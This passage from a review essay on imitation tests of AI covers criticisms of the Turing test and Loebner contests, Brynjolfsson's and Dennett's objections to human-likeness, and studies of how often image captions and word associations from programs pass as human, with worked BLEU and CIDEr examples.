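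Such pairs show that the two measures can rank programs differently, but not that the measures are nearly unrelated. Even if the true correlation were as high as 0.7, the measures would rank about a quarter of all pairs in opposite orders, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Nine programs form 36 pairs, so we should expect about nine such pairs.

Nine programs are also too few to show that the correlation is near zero. Even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.66 to +0.66. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take nearly a hundred programs, and more if many of them shared training data or methods.

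Another difficulty is that BLEU and CIDEr reward captions for resembling human ones rather than measuring correctness directly, so the study compares two measures of resemblance to people. A weak correlation between them might mean that being right is different from seeming human, but it might also mean that counting shared words is a crude way to assess a caption.

The other tasks provide little evidence that human-likeness is separate from accuracy. Word association and open conversation have no correct answers, so human-likeness can't be compared with accuracy there. In object naming, Detectron did very well on standard measures and was also by far the best at imitating people, which suggests that the two may go together, though this is only one program.

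An eye-movement experiment helps clarify how task performance and human-likeness are related. The researchers took IVSN, a program that predicts where people look when they search a picture for an object, and removed the part that uses information about that object. The program needed this information for the search, and without it, judges could easily tell its eye movements from a person's. In the catch trials, judges likewise usually attributed a caption made of one repeated word to a machine. Very poor performance is easy to spot, so the two measures must be related across the whole range from nonsense to good answers. The claim that they are independent is plausible only among programs that already do the task fairly well.

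### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen also give a reason to run imitation tests that does not depend on intelligence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an earlier version of their three-party study, they describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can replace a real person in a conversation without the other person noticing. They argue that such systems could automate jobs and disrupt society by taking over people's social and economic roles.

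Substitutability is a narrower idea than resemblance. A machine may be a successful substitute for a person as long as whoever is talking to it doesn't notice the difference, even if a detector would notice at once. Human judges should therefore measure it, even if they have mistaken ideas about how people behave, and live conversation is the most relevant task. Zhang and colleagues defend their offline version by noting that people on social media often watch two accounts talk and wonder whether either is human. It is harder to think of someone who needs to know whether a person or a machine named the main colour of a picture, although websites do use picture puzzles to keep automated programs out.

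Passing as human is not enough to do most jobs, and AI can take over jobs without it. A customer-service chatbot can sound human for five minutes and still be unable to arrange a refund. A company can also replace its staff with a chatbot that every customer knows is a machine. Passing matters most when people value a conversation because they believe they are talking to a person, as in online friendship, or when a fraud depends on that belief.

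In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, an article about the 2026 results, Jones warns that people who meet strangers online should be "much less confident" that they are talking to a human. The warning applies to strangers because the judges in these studies had no history with the witness, whereas a friend could ask about something the two of them did last summer.

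## The case that human-likeness is the wrong target

Some critics of imitation tests call human-likeness a poor scientific goal, because the standard keeps shifting and simple tricks can meet it. Others expect that when machines succeed at imitating humans, people will lose jobs, bargaining power and trust in one another.

### A standard that moves with the judge

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford urge AI researchers to move the test "from the textbooks to the history books". They first object to its design. Psychology students are taught not to run experiments that aim to detect nothing, yet a machine passes an imitation test when the judge finds no difference. That result could mean that the machine is as good as it seems or that the judge asked the wrong questions. We would need an account of intelligence to know which questions were right, and Turing had hoped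 to do without one.

They also argue that the game has no stable end point. In Turing's original version, where a man pretends to be a woman, a well-informed judge might know the linguist Robin Lakoff's finding that American women tended to use a wider range of colour words, such as "crimson" and "scarlet" where men said "red". The man then has to learn about colour words and every other difference that linguists later discover. Judges' expectations also change. Some people found ELIZA quite human-like when it first appeared, but by the 1990s judges could immediately tell that a program like it was a machine.

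Much of this is a problem only if a single judge decides the result. Researchers can recruit many judges from a stated population and report how much they differ, as pollsters do with voters, whose opinions also change. An equivalence test addresses the worry about detecting nothing, because it requires positive evidence that any difference is small. Comparing scores across decades is harder, but entering the same old program each time would help. If ELIZA's win rate fell from 23 percent to 10 percent, judges had probably become harder to fool. However, researchers can't learn what the best possible judge would find by sampling ordinary judges.

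An imitation test can detect partial success, although Hayes and Ford claim it can detect only complete success. Jones and Bergen reported win rates from 21 to 73 percent. But these rates measure how closely a system resembles people, not how intelligent it is. Hayes and Ford point out that a dog would never win an imitation game. Neither would a brick, so the test misses abilities that a dog has and a brick lacks, such as finding its way home.

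They claim that half of humanity would fail, because the judge must call one of the two players a machine. This argument is also weaker than it looks, because two equally convincing people would each win about half their games, and that score counts as a match. But they are right that a machine's result depends on the person it plays against.

### The Shakespeare expert and the 13-year-old boy

The first Loebner contest, held in Boston in November 1991, shows how much one unusual person can matter. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who refereed it, criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), though he later defended Turing's own test against Block. Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, spent about seven minutes with each of eight witnesses, six of them programs and two of them people. Each witness had a single topic, and the rules forbade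 judges to use "trickery or guile".

One of the human participants, Cynthia Clay, talked about Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a machine, at least one of them because no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two such judges. Hayes and Ford give a slightly different reason for the mistake, which is that she wrote long, polished paragraphs.

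Mistaking Clay for a machine could also help the programs. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and computer faults had cut the number of humans from four to two. Any judge who called Clay a machine therefore had to call a program human or, as two judges did, ignore the instructions. Shieber thinks this may explain one or two of the programs' passes. The remedy is to use many human witnesses and assign them to judges at random. With fifty human witnesses in 1991, Clay would have supplied 2 percent of the human conversations instead of half.

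The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, convinced five of the ten judges, and a newspaper reported "Computer fools half of human panel". But across all six programs, judges said "human" only 8 times out of 60, or 13 percent. Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so the program's nonsensical replies could pass as whimsy. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have told that it was a program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, and asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

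Shieber calls this trick "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, because they expected paranoid people to ignore questions and change the subject. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the result by proposing a model of a patient who never answers, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

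Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, used the same trick in 2014. At a Royal Society event in London, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The boy supposedly spoke English as a second language, and Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, explained that a boy of that age could claim to know anything without being expected to know everything.

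The trick works by making mistakes less informative. Suppose a muddled answer is ten times as likely from a program as from an English-speaking adult, but only twice as likely as from a boy writing in his second language. A judge who believes the program's claim to be such a boy should then give each muddled answer far less weight. A fairer test would compare the program with real 13-year-olds from Odessa, so that judges could see how such boys write.

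Hayes and Ford conclude that the game calls for "an artificial con artist". One Loebner winner mistyped words on purpose and then corrected them at human speed. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already answered this charge in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992). He argues that fooling someone is no measure of progress, and that the real criterion is a machine whose whole performance matches a person's. Nobody has run that test, which is much more demanding than seven minutes of whimsical conversation, so Harnad's argument supports Turing's idea but not the tests that researchers use.

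Critics still complain about tricks, even though newer programs have replaced the ones that prompted the complaint. In October 2025, speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper called for retiring the test, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. Computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are easy to fool. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that language models arguably pass, but called them "deeply flawed imitators" and complained that society was betting huge sums on general AI partly because they pass. In The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (September 2026), Richard Glover adds that some later versions weakened the test by using only one witness.

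Hall's point applies best to people with no reason to be suspicious, like those who confided in ELIZA. Jones and Bergen's judges, who were looking for a machine, mostly recognized ELIZA as one.

### Flight without feathers

Even a test without loopholes might measure the wrong thing. Hayes and Ford compare AI with flight. For centuries inventors copied birds, and a textbook on aeroplane design still included flapping wings in 1911. The Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, power, stability and steering as separate engineering problems and solving them with unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Hayes and Ford write that hiding a program's inhuman talents to make it seem like a person is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar comparison in their AI textbook, pointing out that aeronautical engineers don't try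 to build machines that can fool pigeons.

Robert French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) illustrates the same mistake with a parable about a Nordic island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers fail to define flight, because moving through the air would include a thrown pebble, staying up would include a balloon, and having wings and feathers would include a penguin. They agree instead to watch a seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, and to certify that the machine flies if no experiment lets them tell which is which. This test detects only flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", so helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses all fail it.

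French's parable shows only that failing an imitation test proves little. His philosophers say that a machine that fails may still fly, and French accepts that anything able to pass Turing's test would be intelligent. He objects that the test is useless in practice because it would reject nearly every intelligent thing that had not lived a human life. Someone can agree with all of this and still hold that a pass is sufficient for intelligence, or evidence of it.

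Imitating humans can be a good way to train a machine even if it is not a good way to judge the result, so the comparison with flight only partly fits language models. They learned by predicting human text, which is closer to copying a bird than to what Hayes and Ford recommended, and they gained many useful abilities this way. But they tend to pass as human only after being given a persona and instructed to be less knowledgeable and less polished, which is like adding a beak and feathers to a plane.

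### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to human-likeness as a goal because he thinks it hurts workers. *The Turing Trap* (2022) distinguishes automation, where a machine does a person's task, from augmentation, where it lets people do things they could not do before. A machine that closely copies a worker's abilities is a good substitute for the worker, so wages fall and more of the gains go to the machine's owners. The trap is that workers who are no longer needed have little power to bargain for a share of those gains, either with employers or through politics.

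Brynjolfsson thinks several groups favour automation more than they should. Engineers like to copy human abilities because people prove that those abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business. Tax law also favours automation. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

He also thinks imitation is the less ambitious goal. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had endless free pottery and tunics but no modern medicine. He proposes replacing the Turing test with benchmarks that reward what people and machines can do together, which Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, call "centaur evaluations". In captioning, such a test might measure whether a person using a program describes pictures to blind readers better than either could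 alone. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, also wants computers to interact with people, not imitate them.

This is a serious argument about the direction of AI research, but little of it concerns imitation tests. By "human-like", Brynjolfsson mostly means able to do what people do, and a machine can take over a job without passing as human. The argument applies at least as much to ordinary benchmarks that score a machine working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make the same argument against those benchmarks in *Position*, and blame the field's focus on autonomous superhuman performance for steering AI towards replacing people.

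Augmentation doesn't guarantee jobs either. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and the number of pilots grew only because demand for air travel grew faster than the number of passengers each pilot could carry. If demand had stayed flat, jet engines would have put pilots out of work.

### Counterfeit people

Dennett had argued that passing an unrestricted test would show real intelligence, but he saw danger in machines that pass too easily. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls programs that pose as humans "counterfeit people" and wants the law to forbid making them or passing them on. He draws on the safeguards against forged money. Many photocopiers detect a pattern on banknotes and won't copy them, and he proposes that phones and computers should likewise detect a hidden mark in machine-made messages and warn the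 user. He also wants severe penalties for anyone who disables the marks, and liability for makers whose programs are misused. These measures are stricter than laws that only require chatbots to disclose what they are.

Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps us predict what it does, so some readers at Daily Nous thought he was contradicting himself by calling such a system counterfeit. Another reader replied that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. That seems right. Even a highly intelligent machine shouldn't tell a lonely stranger that it had a human childhood.

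As with counterfeit money, the harm reaches people who never meet a fake. If forged notes are common, shops start to refuse real ones. Jones's advice to be less confident that strangers online are human is sensible, but anyone who follows it will also doubt some real people, as the judges doubted Clay. Dennett expected this loss of trust even if people learned reliable ways to expose the fakes.

Human-likeness is still worth measuring, because a lawmaker who wants to ban counterfeit people has to know which programs can pass, with whom and for how long, and whether warnings or training help. Researchers can find this out with an imitation test without deceiving anyone in Dennett's sense, because the judges know they may be talking to a machine. The risk comes from publishing the results. A prompt that makes a model pass is as useful to a fraudster as to a researcher, and a public ranking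 of the best imitators could encourage companies to compete for first place.

### Where the three views part

The disagreements come down to a few points, most of which experiments can test.

| Point in dispute | Passing is evidence of intelligence | Human-likeness is a trait of its own | Human-likeness is the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does imitation follow skill? | Yes, if the judge may ask anything | Only loosely | No: tricks can replace skill, and too much skill looks inhuman |
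| Does a pass survive questioning? | It must, or it counts for little | It may differ from task to task | Often not, unless the rules or the persona protect the machine |
| Does it survive better judges? | It should, if the ability is real | Each score holds for the judges tested | Not for long, because judges learn |
| What does it imply for capability? | Broad ability | Ability to imitate people in that task | Very little, and a failure implies even less |
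| What does it imply for safety? | Nothing directly | How easily people could be deceived | That a dangerous product exists |

To settle the first point, researchers need programs that differ in skill at the same task. If the ability to imitate people improves with skill, the more skilled programs should pass more often. If the two are only loosely related, skill should predict passing poorly once programs are reasonably competent. On the critics' view, programs could also pass more often as they improve and then less often once they become better than most people, just as Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare counted against her.

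## Image captions and whether better ones pass more easily as human

Captioning is a good task for testing whether skill helps a program pass as human, because researchers have ranked captioning programs by quality for more than a decade. Some of them also asked judges whether a person or a program had written each caption, years before Zhang and colleagues did.

### The 2015 captioning challenge

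In spring 2015, research groups competed to caption photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which each photo comes with five captions by people. Judges rated the 15 most promising systems and a set of human captions. Two figures decided the winner: the share of captions that judges thought at least as good as a person's, and the share that passed as human. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), whose Google system tied for first place with one from Microsoft Research, give the results in *Show and Tell*:

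| Who wrote the captions | At least as good as a human caption | Passed as human | Correctness (1 to 5) | Detail (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.8% | 67.5% | 4.84 | 3.43 |
| Google | 27.3% | 31.7% | 4.11 | 2.74 |
| Microsoft Research | 26.8% | 32.2% | 4.14 | 2.66 |
| Microsoft Research (Captivator) | 25.0% | 30.1% | 4.15 | 2.57 |
| Montreal/Toronto | 26.2% | 27.2% | 3.93 | 2.83 |
| Berkeley | 24.6% | 26.8% | 3.92 | 2.79 |

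Judges accepted about two thirds of people's captions as human and at most a third of any system's. Among the systems, the three most correct passed most often. The two that gave the most detail passed least often, perhaps because more detail creates more chances for error. These patterns are tentative because there were only five systems, all within six points of one another, but people were far ahead of them on both correctness and detail.

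Judges probably didn't identify the systems by their English. Google's system often copied a caption word for word from its training data, where a person had written it about a different photo. Vinyals and colleagues reported that 80 percent of an early version's captions were such copies, and 60 percent after they changed how it searched for sentences. If 60 of every 100 captions were copies and judges accepted only 32 of the 100, they rejected at least 28 sentences that a person had written. Presumably many of these didn't fit the new photo, or fitted it only vaguely. An imitation test for captions therefore depends on how well the sentence matches the picture, as well as on how it reads.

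Later researchers reused the COCO measures. *Better Understanding Hierarchical Visual Relationship for Image Caption* (2019) reports that 88.2 percent of the best system's captions passed as human, compared with 92.4 percent of captions written by people. For a plain LSTM, the type of network behind Google's 2015 entry, the figure was 57.2 percent. The four systems ranked in the same order on quality as on passing, but this is weak evidence that better captions pass more easily. The people who rated quality had to answer the question "Do the systems produce human-like sentences?", so the two measures were nearly the same.

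### How BLEU and CIDEr score a caption

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most captioning research relies on automatic scores. Two of these, BLEU and CIDEr, compare a caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same picture.

Suppose a photo shows a dog asleep on a sofa, and two people have described it as "a brown dog sleeps on a red sofa" and "a dog asleep on the couch". A program writes "a dog sleeps on a sofa". BLEU-4, the usual version of BLEU, works as follows:

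1. Count the program's single words that occur in a reference. All 6 of 6 do.
2. Count its pairs of neighbouring words. Here 4 of 5 occur in a reference. The exception is "a sofa", because the person wrote "a red sofa".
3. Do the same for runs of three words (2 of 4) and four words (1 of 3).
4. Multiply the four fractions and take the fourth root:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\tfrac{6}{6}\times\tfrac{4}{5}\times\tfrac{2}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.60$$

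BLEU also penalizes captions shorter than the references, but this one is as long as the second reference, so it gets no penalty.

Suppose somebody captions the same photo "sleepy pup hogging the whole couch". Many judges would guess that a person wrote it, but its BLEU-4 score is zero, because only "the" and "couch" occur in a reference and no pair of neighbouring words does.

CIDEr gives more weight to rare words. The weight of a word is

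$$\text{weight} = \ln\frac{\text{number of pictures}}{\text{number of pictures whose references contain the word}}$$

With 1,000 pictures and some invented counts, the words in the example get these weights:

| Word | Pictures whose references contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 0 |
| the | 800 | 0.2 |
| on | 500 | 0.7 |
| brown, red | 100 each | 2.3 |
| dog | 50 | 3.0 |
| sofa, couch | 10 each | 4.6 |
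| sleeps, asleep | 5 each | 5.3 |

CIDEr turns each caption into a list of weights, with a zero for every word the caption lacks. It compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the captions have the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no word that carries weight. All three captions mean nearly the same thing, but the program's caption scores 0.92 against the first reference and only 0.16 against the second, because CIDEr treats "sleeps" and "asleep" as unrelated words, and does the same with "sofa" and "couch". The average is 0.54. CIDEr repeats the calculation for runs of two, three and four words and averages the four results.

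Neither calculation directly measures whether a caption sounds human. In the 2015 challenge, people came first in the judges' ratings but only 13th of 16 on BLEU-4 and sixth on CIDEr. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014), which describes the Microsoft Research system that tied for first place, reports a BLEU-4 score of 29.1 percent for the system and 21.7 percent for people. Yet judges thought the system's captions were as good as a person's only 34 percent of the time. This may be partly because a program trained on many thousands of captions settles on the most common wording, which overlaps with many of the reference captions, while a person has no reason to choose that wording.

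*Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) describes a program trained to tell human captions from machine ones. The paper reports that across 12 of the 2015 systems, the program's scores followed the judges' verdicts much more closely than the overlap measures did.

### Newer systems come close to the human rate

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 photos, a quarter from COCO and the rest from nocaps, which includes kinds of objects missing from COCO. They had 229 online workers write 2,290 captions and ran five systems on the same photos: GIT, OFA, BLIP, ClipCap and a commercial service from Microsoft.

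For one photo, a worker wrote "a woman with an umbrella walking on a pier". OFA's caption, "a person walking on a dock with an umbrella", is accurate but less specific about who was walking. Microsoft's service produced "a person on a swing", which is wrong. A worker described another photo as a girl receiving a certificate at a presentation. GIT's caption described a woman shaking hands with a student, and ClipCap produced "a woman standing in front of a group of people", which covers who is in the picture but not what is happening.

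In 22,680 verdicts, judges called 67 percent of the human captions human and 46 percent of the machine captions machine, for a detectability of 0.57. They identified ClipCap's captions as machine-written 60 percent of the time, but BLIP's only 37 percent. BLIP's captions therefore passed as human in 63 percent of trials, four points below the human captions. If the machine trials were split evenly among the five systems, each system's rate is uncertain by about two points either way, so the gap between BLIP's captions and the human ones is small but probably real.

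These results can be compared with the earlier ones. The last two columns of the table present every test as if judges had seen one caption at a time.

| Test | People passed | Best system passed | Detectability of best system | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO challenge, 2015 | 67.5% | 32.2% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| COCO measures, 2019 | 92.4% | 88.2% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 67% | 63% | 0.52 | 0.11 |

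The 2019 pass rate of 88.2 percent is by far the highest, but the judges in that test called nearly everything human. BLIP imitated human captions better, with a pass rate of 63 percent. Exact comparisons are risky because the tests used different judges and photos, but those differences alone can't explain such a large fall in d′ since 2015. Captioning systems also became much more accurate over the same years, so better captions did pass more easily in this period.

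Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on several tasks helps a system sound human. GIT, OFA and BLIP, the three best imitators, also learned tasks such as answering questions about pictures, whereas ClipCap learned only to write captions. That explanation is plausible, but the systems differ in many other ways, including their designs and training data. Because only one system learned captioning alone, it is impossible to tell from this comparison which difference matters.

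The researchers also checked whether the systems were easier to spot on photos of unfamiliar objects and found no significant difference. With the data from all five systems pooled, the test was large enough to detect a gap of three or four points, but for a single system it could easily have missed a gap of five.

### The writing rules made people harder to recognise

The workers who wrote the human captions had to use at least six words, avoid spelling mistakes and leave out unimportant details. They could not begin with "There is", use special characters such as exclamation marks, call anyone by name, or guess what had happened before, what would happen next or what somebody in the picture might be saying. The website warned them when a caption was too short or contained a special character.

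The rules would still allow a caption such as "sleepy pup hogging the whole couch", but they exclude many things that could show that a person wrote a caption, such as a typo, a nickname or a joke about what someone in the picture is about to say. The researchers had also modelled the rules on those for COCO, and they chose versions of the four open-source systems that developers had tuned on COCO captions. The rules therefore pushed people towards a narrow style that those systems had already learned from thousands of examples.

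The result shows that these systems can pass for a paid worker following a style guide. The test is fair for the plain descriptions that websites attach to pictures for blind readers, but it is a poor test of whether a program could caption someone's holiday photos without their friends noticing. Repeating it with captions written under no rules would show how much the rules matter, and I expect the AI captions would then be easier to detect.

 

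The rules may also explain why judges thought a machine had written a third of the human captions. A judge who expects people to be sloppy or funny will be suspicious of a tidy sentence about a person and an umbrella.

### Systems with higher scores are not always better imitators

Zhang and colleagues scored nine systems on BLEU and CIDEr, which is too few to establish how closely those scores are related to imitation, but individual cases are still informative. GIT outscores BLIP but imitates people less well. SCST was easier to recognise as a machine than the other systems, although its training directly rewards captions for a high CIDEr score. This may be because training for overlap with reference captions does little to make a caption sound human, but SCST is also an older system, and its age could explain the result too.

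Three of the nine were general models that handle both text and images: OpenFlamingo, LLaVA and GPT-4o. Judges found them at least as hard to recognise as the specialised captioning systems. GPT-4o had the advantage of being given almost the same writing rules as the workers, which called for a single plain sentence.

The researchers give ClipCap and GIT as an example of two systems with similar detectability but different captioning scores. This is puzzling, because in their main results ClipCap was the easiest system to recognise and GIT was one of the three strong imitators. Averaging may explain some of this. Both systems share the same p(H|H), so a ten-point gap in how often judges recognise them becomes a five-point gap in detectability.

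### Captions that people prefer to human ones

COCO captions average about ten words, so a program has little room to outdo a person once its caption is correct and mentions the main thing in the picture. Longer descriptions leave more room, and by early 2025 the best programs wrote them better than people did.

For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 votes on pairs of detailed captions by 14 models and by people. The voters were graduate students in language processing, including four of the researchers, and they averaged 142 seconds per pair. They had to choose the caption that was more accurate and covered more of what mattered, with heavy penalties for objects that were not in the picture. The researchers then scored every model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. GPT-4o scored level with people or slightly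 above them, while most of the open-source models scored well below.

CIDEr was almost useless for predicting these votes. It matched the voters' choices on 38 percent of pairs, counting ties as a possible answer, while choosing the longer caption matched them on 59 percent. The correlation between CIDEr's ranking of the models and the voters' ranking was −0.28, which with 14 models is indistinguishable from no relationship. The weak link that Zhang and colleagues found between CIDEr and imitation is therefore weak evidence about whether *good* captions pass as human.

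Cheng and colleagues did not ask voters to identify who wrote each caption, and told them to disregard style. But the paper's examples suggest that voters could often have told easily. In one, a person describes a dog "laying on it's belly", and in another, a person misspells "yacht" as "yahct". GPT-4o's caption for the dog picture has no such slips, mentions the house in the background and ends by saying that the puppy "looks content and relaxed in its outdoor setting". The researchers chose these examples to show GPT-4o doing better than people, so the examples may not be typical. Still, the thoroughness and polish that make such a caption better also make it easy to recognise as AI-written, at least for a judge who has read a few others like it.

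The models' mistakes could also reveal that they weren't human. Gemini 1.5 Pro read a clock as 1:53 when it showed about 1:07, and GPT-4o mini mistook tomato slices for painted shields. So a model can write better captions than people on average and still make errors that few people would make.

A highly skilled model is not necessarily recognisable. GPT-4o did well in the test by Zhang and colleagues, where it had instructions to write one short sentence, and it could just as easily be told to write a long description with a couple of typos. Better models may be harder to spot when they are trying to pass, even if their usual writing makes them easier to spot.

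Researchers could test this with the captions that Cheng and colleagues have already ranked, by showing new judges a human caption and a model's caption for the same picture and asking which one a person wrote. If better captions always passed more easily as human, GPT-4o's would fool the judges most often. If captions can be too good to seem human, one of the weaker models would do better, and GPT-4o would catch up only when instructed to write more like a person.

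## Word association and whether one word reveals its source

A word association has no right answer, unlike a caption, which has to fit a picture. One person might say "butter" when asked what "bread" brings to mind, while another might name a bakery near their school. French argued in 1990 that people form such associations over a lifetime of having a human body and living among others, so questions about them would expose any machine that had not lived that way.

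### French's rating games

French calls a question "subcognitive" if the answer reveals the unconscious network of associations in someone's mind. In his version of the test, the judge first puts such questions to a sample of people. The sample and the human witness share the judge's culture, and the machine poses as a member of it. The judge then asks the human and the machine the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

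His first questions use an effect called priming. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The judge could time both witnesses on many such pairs. To imitate a person, the machine would need information on how strongly each idea brings every other to mind, and in what order. For someone who bakes, the thought of breaking eggs leads to the thought of mixing them with flour, and eventually of taking a cake out of the oven.

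French also offers games that look like ordinary questions, because critics might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. In one, the witness rates invented words, which a machine can't look up, from 0 to 10. French thinks "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal because it calls up "thug", "ugh" and "blob". "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and its hint of "ugly" makes the bear more endearing.

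Another game uses everyday words. The witness might have to rate purses as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows or dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but most people see the connection at once. French suggests a rating of about 4 for dry leaves.

He doesn't think the rules could ban such questions, because any broad set of questions would include some that depend on the same associations. He counts some of Turing's own questions among them.

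Word associations also depend on the body. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would all be different for it, so its associations would differ too. French concludes that typed questions can reveal even physical differences between the witnesses, although Turing hid the witnesses from the judge to keep such differences out of the test.

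### Learning the associations from text

French considered two ways for a machine to get human associations. It could live as people do, which he thought possible in theory but out of reach for the foreseeable future. Or programmers could enter the associations by hand, which he thought hopeless because the possible questions are endless.

Text offers a third way. People write about children hiding in leaves, and a program can pick up the connection without ever having hidden in any. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied to French with a simple program called PMI-IR, which searched 350 million web pages for words that occur together. The initials PMI stand for pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two words meet than they would by chance:

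$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{both words})}{P(\text{first word}) \times P(\text{second word})}$$

Suppose "bread" is on 1 percent of pages and "butter" is on 0.5 percent. By chance, they would appear together on 0.005 percent of pages. If they appear together on 0.2 percent, that is 40 times as often as expected by chance, and the PMI is about 5.3.

A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that PMI-IR failed even on simple subcognitive questions because it could not account for context or how the words in a question relate to one another. PMI is the same when the two words are swapped, so by itself it can't distinguish rating pens as weapons from rating weapons as pens. The rejoinder adds that a clever judge could still expose a program that answered many of these questions well.

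The objection about context is much weaker against language models, which use word order and everything else in the prompt. They also break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so they can connect "Flugly" with "ugly" and "snugly" even if it never appeared in their training data. A judge today would need new examples anyway, because French's paper has been in print for decades and a model may have been trained on it.

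Text could still leave gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows from having a body, such as how a wet sleeve feels against the wrist. French's argument is strongest for associations that depend on such knowledge.

French's scoring rule has a separate problem, which is that it favours a witness who is more average than any real person. In this invented example, the machine has learned roughly what people say on average, while the human witness has some opinions of their own:

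| Question | Average in the sample | Human witness | Machine witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purses as weapons | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Pens as weapons | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Grand pianos as wheelbarrows | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Jackets as blankets | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Total distance from the average | | 6 | 3 |

The judge would pick the machine as the human. Asking a hundred questions instead of four wouldn't help, because a real person would keep straying from the average. A better judge would also find out how far people usually stray and be suspicious of a witness who hardly strays.

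### One cue and one reply

Zhang and colleagues used a much simpler test of associations, with 150 cue words divided equally among nouns, verbs and adjectives and ranging from common to rare. Forty online workers and five programs supplied the replies. In the free version, people named a word they associated with the cue. In the other version, they saw three cues with replies before answering a fourth. The results were similar, so the researchers combined them.

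They also cleaned up the replies from both sources by reducing words to their basic forms, deleting spaces and punctuation, and removing replies that had fewer than three letters or closely resembled the cue, such as "grandiose" for "grand". These filters removed some clues that a reply came from a human and some that it came from a machine. "TV" is a very human reply to "couch", but it is too short. A program that looks for the word closest to "jump" may well find "jumps", which would look mechanical.

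Three of the programs worked that way. Word2Vec (2013) learns an embedding for each word from the words that tend to surround it. The researchers chose its reply from the words whose embeddings were closest to the cue's. They did the same with embeddings from GPT-2 and one version of GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. This method tends to find words that could replace the cue in a sentence. For the cue "Nepal", it is more likely to find "Vietnam", which fits in many of the same sentences, than "mountain", which is related to Nepal but can't replace it.

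The other two programs, Curie and Davinci, were versions of GPT-3 that replied by completing a prompt. The prompt listed three cues with people's replies as examples, then a fourth cue, and the model wrote the word it predicted would come next.

The researchers give these examples:

| Source of the reply | Reply to "memorable" | Reply to "oriental" | Reply to "nepal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | nice | asian | country |
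| Word2Vec | phenomenal | imperial | vietnam |
| GPT-2 | delightful | colonial | pakistan |
| GPT-3 (embedding) | meaningful | eastern | nebraska |
| GPT-3 Curie (prompt) | unforgettable | love | new |
| GPT-3 Davinci (prompt) | delightful | colonial | pakistan |

Some machine replies look odd. "Nebraska" has little in common with "Nepal" except that both are places and start with the same two letters, and "new" may be the start of a longer phrase, since the researchers allowed only one word. But "country" doesn't clearly point to a human either. GPT-2 and Davinci gave identical replies to all three cues, although they worked in different ways. This may be a coincidence or a copying mistake in the examples, but either way, nobody could tell from "delightful" alone which of the two produced it.

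### Judges did little better than chance

The 211 judges gave 2,050 verdicts, about ten each. They correctly identified 58 percent of the human replies and 47 percent of the machine replies, which gives a detectability of 0.53 and a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.13.

Judges took machine replies for human 53 percent of the time, five points less often than replies from people. With about 1,000 verdicts on each source, the 95 percent interval for that gap runs from about one point to nine. The judges could probably tell the sources apart a little, but the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests because each judge gave several verdicts.

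Most of that small ability came from recognising one old program, Word2Vec. Judges identified its replies as machine-made 58 percent of the time, but Davinci's only 41 percent of the time. Davinci therefore passed as human in 59 percent of trials, about as often as people did. The five programs had equal shares of the trials, so judges must have recognised the other three about 45 percent of the time on average. Without Word2Vec, detectability would have been about 0.51.

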